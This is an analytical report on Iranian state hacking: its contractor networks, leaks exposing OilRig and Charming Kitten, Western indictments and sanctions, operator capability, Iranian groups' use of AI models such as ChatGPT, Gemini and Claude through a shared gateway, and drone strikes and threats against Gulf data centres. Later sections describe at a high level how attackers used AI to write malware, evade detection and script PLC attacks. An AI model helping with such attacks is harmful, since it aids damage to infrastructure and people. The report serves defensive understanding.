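French prosecutors want to arrest the officers they blame for the refrigeration attacks, and American prosecutors have been charging Iranian hackers by name since 2016. Many of the people charged worked for private companies, not directly for the IRGC or the MOIS. These contractors give the services cheap labour and some deniability, but the services also have to trust people whose main interest may be money.

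### How the services hire hackers

Recorded Future's *Iran’s Hacker Hierarchy Exposed*, from 2018, gives the fullest description of the contractor system. It relies heavily on a former hacker who had started one of Iran's first online security forums. By his account, the government wanted to hack foreign targets after the protests of 2009, but the best hackers were young, disliked authority and worked for money. Officials feared that foreign intelligence services could buy them. They therefore put politically reliable managers between themselves and the hackers:

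1. An intelligence service decides what it wants to learn or damage.
2. The managers, who have no official post, divide the job into separate tasks.
3. Contractors bid for the tasks. One might write a program that exploits a software flaw, and another might use it to enter a network and stay there.
4. The contractors get paid only when they have achieved the objective.

The former hacker and his contacts estimated that more than 50 contractors were competing for this work. This is an old guess, and they could see only part of the market. However, court documents support the general claim that Iran used contractors, since the Mabna Institute had several government customers and two other companies attacked American banks for the IRGC.

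Paying by results suits the state because the contractor bears the cost of failed attempts. Dividing the work also limits how much any one defector can reveal. DomainTools' *Iran's Intelligence Group 13* says that contractors and front companies also help the IRGC deny involvement. But the companies are often less separate than they look. Recorded Future's *Leaks and Revelations* (2024) found the same people on the boards of several of them. One board member, Masoud Mehrdadi, was also affiliated with the foundation that manages IRGC money, and had a stake or a seat in at least 22 other organisations.

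Iranian universities supply some of the staff for state cyber operations. The IRGC founded Imam Hossein University, and Shahid Beheshti University has an institute for cyberspace research. In April 2018 Recorded Future saw more than 400 connections in six days between that institute and Spanish government and university networks, with large transfers of data. Recorded Future thought the transfers might be theft, but Spanish universities had recently agreed to work more closely with Iranian ones, so the traffic may have been innocent.

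Ravin Academy, a private school that trains hackers, has a clearer link to the state, and several governments have sanctioned it. After data about its trainees leaked, the activist Nariman Gharib said the files documented how the academy prepared possible recruits for the MOIS. Ynetnews' *Data breach blows cover on Iran’s elite hacker academy* points out that many of those listed may not have known about the connection.

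Using contractors leaves the state with less loyalty from its hackers and less control over them. Ahmad Khatibi, whose company Afkar System did work for the IRGC, allegedly broke into the Iranian mining ministry's registration site, sold what he found to people buying mines, and then reported the flaw to the ministry. The allegation comes from Lab Dookhtegan, an anonymous group that publishes leaks about Iranian hackers. Recorded Future could confirm only that public records show Khatibi with a stake in mining.

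In 2018 Recorded Future also warned that Iran might lose control of a destructive attack if it gave the job to contractors it barely trusted. No clear public example has emerged since. The most damaging attacks of 2026, on Stryker and on French refrigeration, came from groups that Western governments say are part of Iran's security services.

### The OilRig leak of 2019

In March 2019 Lab Dookhtegan began publishing the tools and stolen data of OilRig, the MOIS espionage group. Unit 42's *Behind the Scenes with OilRig* counted nearly 13,000 stolen logins and more than 100 webshells, which are hidden programs that let a hacker control a web server remotely. The files concerned 97 organisations in 27 countries. Most of the logins came from a single organisation whose entire list of accounts OilRig had copied, so the number of logins is a poor guide to the number of victims. Security Affairs'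 *OilRig APT tools leaked online* reports that Chronicle, another security company, counted 66 victims.

Lab Dookhtegan also posted names, photographs and phone numbers of people it described as MOIS officers. In a message quoted by SC Magazine, the group said it hoped other Iranians would help expose the government. The group may well consist of Iranian dissidents, but a foreign intelligence service could also pose as dissidents.

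The technical files are almost certainly genuine. Unit 42 had previously captured copies of one OilRig tool but could not unlock the program hidden inside. The leaked copy included its password, and the unlocked program matched one that Unit 42 had described in 2017. The leak also contained software that runs on the hackers' own servers. Victims never see this software, so a forger would have had to invent it. The personal details are less certain. Unit 42 saw no reason to doubt the documents, but it could not verify the identities of the supposed officers or confirm from the files that OilRig worked for the ministry.

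The leak did no lasting damage to OilRig's operations, though Security Affairs had predicted a severe effect. It exposed the group's tools, so any security company could study them and write software to detect them, but in 2023 OilRig spent eight months inside a Middle Eastern government's network.

### Charming Kitten's paperwork

A group calling itself Kitten Busters posted internal files from Charming Kitten on GitHub in autumn 2025, according to Ynetnews' *Iran's 'Department 40'*. *Charming Kitten exposed*, an investigation by the exile broadcaster Iran International, used leaked documents and an unnamed source to identify Charming Kitten as Department 40 of the IRGC Intelligence Organization's counter-intelligence branch.

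The files resemble the records of an ordinary office. DomainTools' *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes monthly forms on which hackers listed their hours, completed tasks and phishing success rates. Supervisors added remarks such as "approved" or "escalate to analysis". An attendance log recorded when staff came and went, and its times matched bursts of phishing and break-ins. Target lists covered mail servers in Turkey, Lebanon, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia, South Korea and Iran itself, with notes on which attempts had failed.

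Iran International reviewed the identities of about 60 staff, many of whom had recruited relatives. The department's head, Abbas Rahravi, ran two front companies with help from his wife, who also led an all-female section called the Sisters. Stolen records went into a database called Kashef, or "Revealer", which combined data on phone calls, flights and locations. It alerted users when two phones of interest appeared in the same place. In its reports, the department claimed access to data from the airlines FlyDubai and EgyptAir. After failing to get into police records in the United Arab Emirates, it targeted a contractor that worked for the police.

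According to the organisational documents, the Sisters' job is to collect intelligence for assassinations. Iran International also reports that the department helped prepare a failed plot to kill Israelis in Istanbul in 2022, but that claim depends on the unnamed source. The documents do not mention the plot, and Iran denies any part in it.

DomainTools concludes from the forms that these people were salaried staff of a state unit, not contractors. On paper, though, they worked for three front companies registered as website designers or management consultants. Both descriptions can be right if the unit's commanders run the companies. Iran's "contractors" therefore include both real businesses with several customers, like Mabna, and state units disguised as businesses. Accounts of where the staff worked differ. DomainTools inferred a single secure building from the attendance log, while Iran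 International lists six locations and some remote work. The log may come from one of the six.

CloudSEK has high confidence that the leak is authentic, though it says some parts remain unverified. The dates follow the Iranian calendar and the bitcoin payments appear in public transaction records, but a careful forger could have arranged both. The source code and leaked passwords are better evidence. The code matches malware that the security company Bitdefender analysed in 2023, and some of the passwords still opened the group's servers. DomainTools relied more on the leak's resemblance to Charming Kitten's known methods, which is weaker evidence because a forger could have copied those methods from published reports.

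A later batch of leaked files contained Charming Kitten's accounts. DomainTools' *The APT35 Dump Episode 4* (2025) reports 55 entries for bitcoin payments between October 2023 and December 2024, averaging about $56. The total, roughly $3,000, probably covers only part of what the group spent on servers and web addresses, which staff rented under false European identities. After the leak, they left servers running and passwords unchanged for weeks. The exposure did not stop the group's phishing, and by February 2026 it was sending false invitations to an American think-tank expert.

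Leaks about people need more caution than leaks about tools. Recorded Future warns that dissident sources often contradict one another and that people inside Iran may feed them false information. But they are sometimes right. In 2021 dissidents reported that an IRGC cyber officer who used two false names was called Amir Yariab, and in September 2026 the US State Department offered a reward for information about Amir Yaryab. People who pass on such secrets take great risks. Iran executed Ruhollah Zam, who had published claims about the IRGC's hackers, and Iranian agents reportedly killed another dissident source, Masoud Molavi, in Turkey.

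### Western measures since 2016

Western governments mainly use three tools against named hackers. An indictment lets the United States ask other countries to arrest and extradite the hacker. Sanctions freeze any property the hacker has in the United States and forbid Americans to do business with them. The State Department also offers up to $10 million for information about people who hack American infrastructure for a foreign government. The table lists the main measures, including some that do not target individuals.

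| Date | Measure | Whom it names |
|---|---|---|
| March 2016 | US indictment | Seven men from ITSecTeam and Mersad (attacks on banks) |
| March 2018 | US indictment and sanctions | Nine members of the Mabna Institute |
| September 2020 | Three US indictments | Seven people (defacements; data theft; hacking of aerospace and satellite companies) |
| November 2021 | US indictment and sanctions | Two contractors for Emennet Pasargad (2020 election) |
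| September 2022 | US indictment and sanctions | Three men, including Ahmad Khatibi (extortion) |
| February 2024 | US sanctions on the IRGC's cyber command; rewards followed | Six officials (water utilities) |
| April 2024 | US indictment, sanctions and reward | Four men (government departments and defence contractors) |
| September 2024 | US indictment | Three IRGC employees (Trump campaign) |
| March 2026 | US seizure of four websites | Handala and other MOIS personas |
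| August 2026 | US indictment and rewards | 17 Mabna members: the nine from 2018 and eight more |
| August 2026 | US sanctions | Five people in a MOIS-directed group, four of them also in the Mabna indictment |
| September 2026 | US reward | Amir Yaryab |
| November 2026 | French request for arrest warrants | The head of Shahid Kaveh, two deputies and suspects not yet identified |

The United States increasingly takes several measures at once. On one day in April 2024, prosecutors announced charges, the Treasury imposed sanctions and the State Department offered a reward. The most serious charges in the August 2026 indictment carry up to 20 years in prison, but the defendants can be sentenced only if the United States can bring them to court.

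France had rarely blamed a particular country for a cyberattack. This time it summoned Iran's ambassador, said it would seek European sanctions and reserved the right to take further steps, some of them undisclosed (Poireault, 2026, *France Blames Iran for Supermarket Fridge Hack*). The French report named Mahdi Lashgarian and Reza Salarvand as commanders of Shahid Kaveh. Martin notes that Salarvand had not previously been identified in public. The report also named Hamid Reza Lashgarian as head of the IRGC's cyber command. Two months earlier, the State Department had identified Yaryab as holding that post. The command may have changed leaders, or one of the governments may have got a name or title wrong.

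The August 2026 sanctions also affect people who have nothing to do with hacking. The U.S. Treasury gave itself the power to sanction anyone who works in Iran's technology sector. On the same day, it suspended licences that had allowed Iranians some access to American academic life. If these measures make it harder for honest Iranian programmers to study or work abroad, the state's contractors may have more people to recruit.

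### What three groups did after exposure

If indictments and sanctions deter hacking, a group should hack less or stop after a government names its members. The Mabna Institute, Emennet Pasargad and CyberAv3ngers are useful tests because there is a public record of their activity before and after the naming.

**Mabna carried on, and part of it changed employer.** New phishing of universities began within days of the March 2018 indictment. According to Iran International's *Hackers without borders*, part of the network later reorganised as "Project Sonbol" and took direction from the MOIS instead of the IRGC. This claim comes from the broadcaster's own sources but is supported by the Treasury's statement that Behzad Mesri and Mojtaba Ghal'eh-Kuhi have led a group working for the MOIS since at least summer 2023. The group's targets are more sensitive than the journals Mabna used to steal. Its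 members stole data from American energy, defence, healthcare, technology and financial companies, and in 2024 broke into local, state and federal government offices.

None of the nine men charged in 2018 appears in the Treasury's description of the later group. Exposure may have made them less useful, or they may have stayed with other work. Mesri is a clear counterexample to the first explanation, since American prosecutors had already charged him in 2017 over the hacking of HBO, and the Treasury had sanctioned him in 2018 and 2019.

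**Emennet Pasargad** was called Net Peygard Samavat when the US Treasury sanctioned it in February 2019. Under a new name, it interfered in the 2020 US election. Charges and more sanctions followed in November 2021, and in January 2023 it attacked *Charlie Hebdo*. Iranian public records show that the company went into liquidation on 10 August 2023 and that its liquidator was a board member already under sanctions. By October, Lab Dookhtegan was reporting a successor called Ayandeh Sazan Sepehr Aria. Recorded Future says these changes appear to be attempts to avoid sanctions. The French authorities say the same unit broke into a display company during the 2024 Paris Olympics.

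**CyberAv3ngers kept preparing between its large campaigns in the United States.** Its campaign against American water utilities ended in January 2024, just before the sanctions on six officials of the IRGC's cyber command. Its next known large campaign in the country began in March 2026. In between, the unit behind it was renting servers for the new campaign and already had software for more makes of controller. The group was probably quiet more because it was preparing than because it feared sanctions. France says Mahdi Lashgarian, one of the six officials, was still a commander in 2026.

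None of the three groups stopped, but the measures may still have had some effect, because nobody knows how much the groups would have done without them. The war also gave Iran much stronger reasons to attack in 2026, which could hide a modest deterrent effect, though a measure that works only when Iran has little reason to attack is a weak deterrent.

The attacks on American banks stopped in mid-2013, nearly three years before the indictment. Iran had just elected Hassan Rouhani, who wanted a nuclear agreement, and serious talks began that autumn. The timing suggests that diplomacy influenced that campaign more than the threat of prosecution did, though this is only one case.

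### How many arrests

The American indictments in the table name 43 different people, and no government appears to have announced the arrest of any of them. The four men charged in April 2024 were still at large when the U.S. Department of Justice published *Justice Department Charges Four Iranian Nationals*, although prosecutors had made the charges against one of them public two months earlier.

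Iranian hackers have been arrested in other cases. Turkish police arrested Nima Golestaneh in 2013 for breaking into a Vermont company that made software for designing projectiles. Turkey extradited him to the United States, where he pleaded guilty in 2015. President Obama pardoned him soon afterwards, in January 2016, as part of a prisoner exchange with Iran. American prosecutors later accused his associates of selling the software to Iranian military and government customers. In January 2025 American agents arrested Sina Gholinejad, an Iranian who had taken part in ransomware attacks on Baltimore and other cities, at an airport in North Carolina. Gholinejad, who was an ordinary criminal rather than a state hacker, also pleaded guilty.

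These cases show that some Iranian hackers travel, even to the United States. But an arrest abroad does not always lead to a trial. In December 2024 Italy detained an Iranian engineer whom the United States accused of supplying drone technology. Three days later Iran arrested an Italian journalist, Cecilia Sala. Iran released her in January, and Italy freed the engineer a few days afterwards. A French or American warrant for an IRGC commander could put travellers in Iran at similar risk of arrest.

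### Whether naming hackers is still worthwhile

Axios' *DOJ charges Iranian hackers in data-stealing scheme* (2022) notes that an indictment makes it hard for defendants to leave their home country without risking arrest. A 25-year-old contract programmer who hopes to work in Germany or Canada has a lot to lose from that, while a senior IRGC officer probably never planned to go to either country. Charges may therefore deter potential recruits more than people Iran already employs.

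Recorded Future judged in 2024 that indictments probably make it harder for contractors to recruit openly. Its evidence is that exposed companies keep closing and changing their names, which suggests that publicity harms them. But it has no figures on recruitment, and companies can avoid the problem by registering new names. Department 40's practice of hiring relatives could reflect a shortage of willing outsiders, but relatives are also easier to trust with secrets.

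Sanctions seem to add little to the cost of hacking, even though they can cut people off from banks and reputable suppliers. Charming Kitten's staff could rent a server with a false name and about $56 in bitcoin, and a hosting company that does not know its customer is Iranian has no reason to refuse. Sanctions may matter more to people who also own property or run a legitimate business. Khatibi's mining interests, for example, would be harder to finance or sell abroad.

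The best-supported benefit of indictments and joint warnings is that they can give victims and other governments names, methods, email addresses and bitcoin accounts to compare with their own evidence. This is useful even if no hacker is deterred. France's report on the refrigeration attacks named two men whom the United States had already identified, and companies can search their own records for published server addresses. Rewards may also help by making colleagues suspicious of one another in a system where there is already little trust. Nobody outside the American government knows whether the rewards have produced useful information.

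The case against relying on these measures is that the state protects the most important people, who act on its orders. They can spend their whole careers in Iran, where a foreign indictment may even count in their favour. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told Poireault that too often a government names an attacker and then nothing happens, so attackers learn that "the cost of doing this is close to zero". His assessment seems roughly right for IRGC commanders.

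Far harsher measures have not stopped the hacking either. Israeli airstrikes killed the official who oversaw Handala's operators days before the Stryker attack. The attack may have been ready before he died, but Handala was still publishing stolen documents and threats in December.

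## How capable Iranian operators are against well-defended targets

Iranian hackers have kept working despite sanctions, leaks and airstrikes, which is evidence of persistence more than skill. Most of their known victims had left attackers a way in, such as a controller with its default password or an outdated firewall. Six measures help to show how well Iranian groups would do against a harder target, such as a company with a good security team.

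| Measure | What a highly skilled group would do |
|---|---|
| Zero-days | Find or buy unknown flaws and use them regularly |
| Speed | Exploit a newly published flaw before most owners have fixed it |
| Time undetected | Stay for months in a network that somebody is monitoring |
| Cloud skill | Turn one stolen login into control of a company's cloud accounts |
| Secrecy | Keep its servers, tools and staff hidden from investigators |
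| Hardened targets | Get in despite hardware keys and monitoring |

### Zero-days and newly published flaws

Iranian groups rarely use zero-days, as far as outsiders can tell. In the first half of 2026, the Russia-aligned group Pawn Storm exploited a previously unknown flaw in Microsoft Office, according to Trend Micro's *APT Activity Roundup 2026*. The Iranian group MuddyWater, which Trend Micro calls Earth Vetala, was scanning for a flaw that had recently become public. Some zero-day attacks go unnoticed, so Iranian groups may use them more often than is known. But researchers have seen so many of the groups' servers, tools and internal files that they would probably have found a regular supply of zero-days.

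The groups are better at exploiting known flaws quickly. In 2017 the security company FireEye caught OilRig using a flaw in Microsoft Office less than a week after Microsoft fixed it. Microsoft reported in April 2023 that part of Charming Kitten used to take weeks to adopt published attack code. In January 2023 the same hackers exploited a flaw in an IT-management program on the day somebody published working code for it, and in February they exploited another program within five days. The makers had fixed both programs before the code appeared, so a company that installed updates promptly would have been safe. Copying published code is also much easier than finding a new flaw.

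### How long they stay and what they give away

Some Iranian groups stay in networks for many months. OilRig spent eight months inside one Middle Eastern government's network, and the hackers who attacked Albania stayed for about 14. In 2025 the security company Fortinet described an even longer intrusion at a critical infrastructure organisation in the Middle East, which lasted from at least May 2023 to February 2025. The hackers, whose methods overlapped with Pioneer Kitten's, got in with stolen remote-access passwords and linked several tools to move between separated parts of the network. They studied systems close to the industrial equipment, but Fortinet found no sign that they had disrupted it. After the organisation removed them, they tried to return through a software flaw and by phishing employees.

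The Fortinet case is among the best public evidence that Iranian hackers can work their way through a network with internal barriers. By comparison, the median intrusion Mandiant investigated in 2024 went undetected for 11 days. That figure includes ransomware gangs, which reveal themselves by demanding money, so spies would go undetected for longer even with the same skill. The length of a stay also depends as much on the victim's monitoring as on the intruder's skill.

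The groups are worst at keeping their own operations secret. In May 2020 IBM researchers found more than 40 gigabytes of Charming Kitten's files on a misconfigured server, including nearly five hours of training videos. An operator had recorded himself copying contacts, photographs and stored files from stolen accounts, including those of a member of the US Navy and an officer in the Greek navy. The group was not much more careful by 2025, when its staff left passwords unchanged for weeks after somebody leaked its internal records.

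Iranian operators' use of AI has introduced new mistakes. Recorded Future's *AI Has Enhanced Iran's Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* reports that Group-IB found emojis in four places in the debugging messages of a MuddyWater backdoor. AI models often add emojis to code, which human programmers rarely do, and the operator had apparently not removed them before using the program. But AI can also remove clues such as a programmer's habits or poor English, which would make attribution harder.

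Poor secrecy helps defenders, but it harms Iran less than it would harm a criminal gang, because the state protects its hackers from arrest. There are some signs that the hackers' secrecy is improving. Markus Mueller of the industrial security company Nozomi Networks said that groups aligned with Iran had recently become less vocal about their operations (Sabin, 2026, *Iran's hackers are building out an AI arsenal*).

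### Cloud accounts, hardware keys and monitoring

In 2023 Microsoft described a campaign in which APT33, an IRGC group, tried common passwords against thousands of organisations between February and July. During part of the campaign, the group worked almost entirely between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m. Tehran time. In a few of the networks it entered, it mapped the victim's cloud accounts with tools made for security testers. In one intrusion it forged the signed tokens that a cloud service accepts as proof that a user has already logged in, so it needed no password or second factor. The forgery took skill, though the group's first step, guessing common passwords, was crude.

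The destruction at Stryker and the deletion of cloud storage in the DarkBit case also suggest that Iranian groups know how to do damage with a cloud administrator's account. There is much less evidence that they can take over such an account at a careful company.

No public report appears to describe Iranian hackers using a fake login page to get past a hardware security key. But they can break into accounts in other ways, such as copying session cookies or persuading employees to add the hackers' devices to their accounts. To stop these methods, a company that uses hardware keys also has to notice a new device or an unfamiliar program.

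Nobody can calculate how often Iranian groups fail against well-defended companies, because a company that blocks an attack has little reason to announce it. ESET found that defenders can block MuddyWater fairly easily, which suggests that good monitoring works against at least one major group. Iranian hackers who failed to breach such a company would probably try its suppliers or its employees' home computers next.

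### Whether skill or willingness has grown

Analysts have long placed Iran below the leading cyber powers. Anderson and Sadjadpour wrote in 2018 that observers generally saw it as a third-tier threat, though one that exploited badly prepared targets effectively. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Political Wire, wrote in November 2026 that Iran had long been seen as "second-tier" and less sophisticated than China, Russia or North Korea. Iran's record on zero-days and secrecy supports that ranking.

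Some experts now think it is out of date. Paul Nakasone, who led the NSA and the US military's Cyber Command until early 2024, told Sabin that both the capabilities of Iranian hackers and their willingness to use them had changed. "This is a different level, and they are really hitting hard," he said. Nakasone may not see current intelligence, however. Sean Tufts of Claroty, which protects industrial equipment, put more weight on willingness. He thought geopolitics was driving more of the increase in industrial hacking than AI was, and said the Iranians had "taken the gloves off".

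The choice of targets supports Tufts's assessment. In the summer of 2026, suspected Iranian hackers attacked refrigeration at shops on American military bases. American officials are also investigating whether Iran was behind cyberattacks on as many as 50 commercial ships. If Iran carried out these attacks, it is hitting a wider range of targets. But the known industrial attacks have mostly involved equipment that its owners left exposed. If the hackers had become much more skilled overall, well-protected companies should also have started to report serious break-ins, and few have.

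According to the French government, Shahid Kaveh had software for controlling three major makes of industrial equipment by June 2024, long before the most harmful attacks. Iran therefore seems to have had some of the ability needed for those attacks before it was willing to use it.

However, the altered safety logic of 2026 suggests that Iranian operators have become better at tampering with controllers. CyberAv3ngers may also be trying to reach better-protected equipment. IntelFusions' *Iranian OT hackers add AI to their attack workflow* (2026) reports that between August and October servers linked to the group scanned or tried to exploit Fortinet firewalls in Israel, Jordan and four Gulf states. Such firewalls often separate industrial networks from the internet. If the group could regularly get through them, it would no longer depend on finding controllers connected directly to the internet,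 but so far researchers have reported only attempts.

### From chatbot questions to attack code

The first detailed evidence of CyberAv3ngers using AI came in October 2024, when OpenAI banned ChatGPT accounts that appeared to belong to the group. According to OpenAI's *CyberAv3ngers* (2024), the users asked for default passwords for industrial devices, the names of electricity companies in Jordan, and help fixing code. They also asked how to hide malicious code and how to collect passwords after a break-in.

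OpenAI concluded that its models gave the group only limited help, which the group could have got from ordinary public tools. The company had an interest in reaching that conclusion, but the group's questions support it, because a search engine could have answered many of them. The questions also suggest that some of the operators were not very experienced.

In January 2025 Google said that Iranian groups used its Gemini model more than any other state-backed hackers did, according to Iran International's *Google says Iran-backed hackers use its Gemini AI for research*. Heavy use doesn't show skill, and Google's count would leave out groups that used other companies' models. By February 2026 the Iranian group APT42 was using Gemini to write and debug malicious tools and to research how to exploit flaws. It also gave the model a target's biography and asked it to create a persona that the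 target would reply to.

Ynetnews' *Google*, a news report on the company's September 2026 findings, adds that APT42 was using AI models to help build its attack infrastructure. The group was also experimenting with taking apart software licensing systems, which Google saw as an attempt to get around corporate defences. This experimenting is more ambitious than writing a phishing email, but it is not a successful break-in.

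Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) names China and North Korea as the states with a particular interest in using AI to find software flaws, and mentions Iran only in connection with propaganda. It also describes the first zero-day attack code that Google believed was developed with AI. Criminals had planned to use the code to get past the second login step in a popular administration tool, though they would still have needed a valid password.

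Recorded Future judged in July that AI had made Iranian hackers faster without fundamentally changing what they could do. They still relied on phishing, stolen passwords, wipers and leaks. In one of its examples, Ababil of Minab, a persona probably tied to the MOIS, reportedly used ChatGPT to improve a script for deleting databases. It used the script in April against Vyncs, an American vehicle-tracking service. In another, RedKitten's operators built a campaign quickly with AI, but the security company HarfangLab thought the result showed a "lack of deep technical understanding".

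### The August advisory on Siemens controllers

In August 2026 five American agencies warned that hackers were using AI to write attack scripts for Siemens controllers. *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, 2026) describes a fairly simple method. The hackers used internet-scanning services to find exposed controllers that ran old software or had weak passwords. They combined a free programming library with AI-written code to make a tool that could read and change a controller's memory and program, and disguised it as an ordinary monitoring tool.

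The agencies thought the hackers were mainly studying their targets, testing the scripts on particular models and preparing to cause disruption later. They warned that AI "dramatically" reduces the expertise and time needed for such work. But the flaws were already known, and the main advice was still to install updates, set strong passwords and take controllers off the internet.

The advisory is weaker evidence about Iran than some summaries imply. It names no country and does not explain how the agencies knew that AI had written the scripts. The security company Anomali (2026) attributes the activity to CyberAv3ngers. This is plausible because the FBI had linked attacks on Siemens equipment to Iranian-affiliated hackers a month earlier. However, other groups could have used the same free library and public information.

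### A shared gateway to several models

Recorded Future published stronger evidence about CyberAv3ngers in November. IntelFusions reports that the company's researchers found privately hosted chat programs for Persian speakers and a configuration for LiteLLM, a free program that gives users access to several AI models through one interface. They also found that servers the group uses to hide its location had contacted servers that host Claude, Anthropic's model.

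With a gateway, a team can share access and change models without rebuilding its tools. If one company bans the team's account, the team can switch to another company's model, so a ban like OpenAI's in 2024 would disrupt it less. The group's use of a gateway suggests that AI has become part of its routine work, rather than something a few operators try in their own chatbot accounts.

The researchers considered it likely, but not certain, that operators linked to the group used the servers with the gateway. They had not confirmed any specific misuse of Claude, and a connection to a server doesn't show what anyone asked the model. Sabin reports that the researchers had also not linked the group's servers to the French refrigeration attacks or established that AI played a part in them. In late November they saw active servers that looked ready for use, but no new targets. LiteLLM is an ordinary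 tool that many honest companies use.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) includes no Iranian case among its examples of hacking with Claude. It describes only selected cases from December 2025 to August 2026, before Recorded Future found the gateway, so it does little to confirm or contradict Recorded Future's findings.

### Six months of research in 28 minutes

Claroty tested how much AI could speed up research on the Danfoss refrigeration equipment that hackers attacked in Europe. Tufts told Sabin that the company used AI to reproduce six months of manual research in 28 minutes, at a cost of about $6. If the manual research took one person six months of full-time work, or roughly 1,000 hours, the AI was about 2,000 times faster.

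Obscurity used to give many industrial devices some protection. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) argues that a shortage of specialist knowledge had limited attacks on industrial plants, and that AI now supplies this knowledge. CloudSEK used an AI model to repeat CyberAv3ngers' research and estimated that an attacker could get a list of exposed American devices with known default passwords in under five minutes.

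However, Claroty's test probably understates the work an attacker would face. The company had already done the research, so its staff knew what to ask and could recognise a correct answer. An attacker starting from nothing might need longer and have to buy the equipment to check that an attack worked.

The test also covered only one part of an attack. To overheat refrigerators on a hardened network, hackers would have to:

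1. get a working login or control of an employee's computer;
2. cross from the office network to the one that runs the equipment;
3. avoid setting off an alarm while they look around;
4. work out which settings to change.

Claroty's result is relevant to the last step. That step may have been most of the work in the French attack, because the hackers could reach the controllers over the internet. At a well-defended company, they would have to complete the first three steps before knowing how a refrigerator works could help them.

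AI can help with those steps too, as Anthropic found in cases involving other hackers. A Russian espionage group used AI agents to test its malware against security products and rebuild it until they no longer detected it. Criminals went from one stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud in about three hours. A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates had AI search for flaws around the clock, and one of its automated workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month.

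None of these hackers used Anthropic's strongest models. Iran could probably copy much of what they did, since free programs that automate break-ins are already spreading. IntelFusions reports that Recorded Future counted 2,978 servers running one of them, ARTEX, on 19 November, about twice as many as a month earlier. Iran's current lack of zero-days is therefore weak evidence that it will continue to lack them.

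Hardware keys and separate industrial networks would still stop many of Iran's usual methods. But the industrial security company Dragos expects defences that rely only on keeping intruders out to become less effective as AI improves, according to ProcessOnline's *Adversaries leveraging public AI tools to target OT systems*. Companies will also need to detect hackers who get through, and should assume those hackers understand the equipment they find.

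## Iran's motives and means for attacking AI companies

Iran has used drones to attack data centres that technology companies depend on. Its officials now threaten to hit AI data centres in the Gulf if the United States resumes its strikes. There is much less public evidence that Iranian hackers have broken into the companies that train AI models.

### Strikes on data centres and threats to companies

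On 1 March 2026, the second day of the war, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Another landed near a third centre, in Bahrain, and damaged it. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon said the strikes caused structural damage and disrupted power. Banking, payment and ride-hailing services across the Gulf were disrupted for more than 24 hours, according to Small Wars Journal (2026).

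Cloud companies try to prevent such failures by dividing each region into availability zones, groups of data centres with separate power and networks. A customer with copies in two zones can normally keep running if one zone fails. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* reports that the strikes took two of the three zones in Amazon's Emirati region offline, so even a customer with copies in two zones could have lost access to both.

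Amazon reported more disruption in Bahrain in late March after drone activity there. Verdict's *Amazon’s Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say* describes another reported strike on 1 April. Amazon did not immediately comment on that strike.

Iran also published lists of targets. In mid-March Tasnim, a news agency affiliated with the IRGC, named the Gulf and Israeli offices and infrastructure of companies such as Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle, according to Tech Newsday's *U.S. tech companies named as targets in Iran escalation warning* (2026). CSIS counted 29 technology facilities on Iran's expanded target list that month.

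On 31 March the IRGC named 18 companies that it would treat as military targets. The full list, published by bne IntelliNews, includes Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Palantir and the Emirati AI company G42, but also JP Morgan, Tesla and Boeing. Quartz reported that the IRGC said it would destroy an American company for every assassination, starting the next evening. The IRGC also advised the companies' employees to leave their workplaces "to preserve their lives", according to a translation quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation.

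The list of 18 was a poor guide to what Iran would attack or threaten, because it left out OpenAI and Amazon, whose data centres Iran had already hit. Three days after the list came out, an IRGC general, Ebrahim Zolfaghari, released a video with a satellite image of Stargate UAE, a data centre under construction in Abu Dhabi for OpenAI and its partners. eWeek's *Iran Threatens 'Annihilation' of OpenAI’s $30B Stargate Data Center in Abu Dhabi* reports that this was the first time the IRGC had singled out a particular facility. The article puts the data centre's planned cost at $30 billion and the number of Nvidia processors at 500,000.

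Zolfaghari made the threat conditional on the United States bombing Iranian power and desalination plants. Iran had not attacked the data centre by 6 April, according to the OECD's *Iran Threatens Destruction of Stargate AI Data Center in Abu Dhabi* (2026), and a ceasefire began two days later. Ynet's *Iran targets OpenAI’s $30B UAE data center, threatens ‘total destruction’ in warning* reports that the Emirates were preparing air defences around the site.

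The threats resumed in October, when Press TV's *Inside America’s $2 trillion digital footprint in West Asia* (2026) warned that further American attacks could endanger data centres, AI facilities and undersea cables in the region. *Iran threatens US-owned data centers* (Cook, 2026) reports that on 30 November Mohsen Rezaei, the head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, told CNN that Iran could cause the "greatest economic crisis of the century" by attacking data centres. *Local Americans Beg Iran to Blow Up the Data Centers* (Landymore, 2026) quotes him as saying, "This time we will also target artificial intelligence data centers," which implies that Iran did not consider the Amazon sites to be AI centres.

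Iran has already hit a data centre, so its threat to do so again is credible, but the predicted economic crisis is not. Stephen N R (2026) points out in *Iran threatens to turn America’s AI boom into an economic nightmare* that Rezaei offered no evidence for the crisis, that Gulf states have intercepted many Iranian weapons, and that the International Energy Agency expects the United States to have about half of the world's data centre market by 2030.

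It is unclear whether Iranian hackers have ever broken into a leading AI developer. In the closest known case, Pay2Key published internal files from Habana Labs, an Israeli designer of AI processors, in 2020. The Iranian cases that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in autumn 2026 involved people misusing the companies' models, not breaking into the companies. An AI company might not notice or announce a break-in by a careful intruder, so the lack of a well-known case is only weak evidence that none has happened.

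### What Iran could want

Punishment is the best-documented motive. Iranian state media said Iran had targeted Amazon in Bahrain because the company supported the US military, according to Torre News' *Amazon's Bahrain data center targeted by Iran for support of U.S. military* (2026). The IRGC accused American technology and AI companies of being "the primary element in designing and tracking assassination targets".

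That accusation is unproven, but the companies do work for the US and Israeli governments. In 2022 the US Defense Department gave Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle a shared cloud contract worth up to $9 billion, and Amazon and Google have supplied the Israeli government under a 2021 deal. In 2025 the department also awarded AI contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) argues that the United States made the Gulf's data centres targets by using them for military purposes. This argument helps explain Iran's choice of targets, although banks and taxi services relied on the same buildings.

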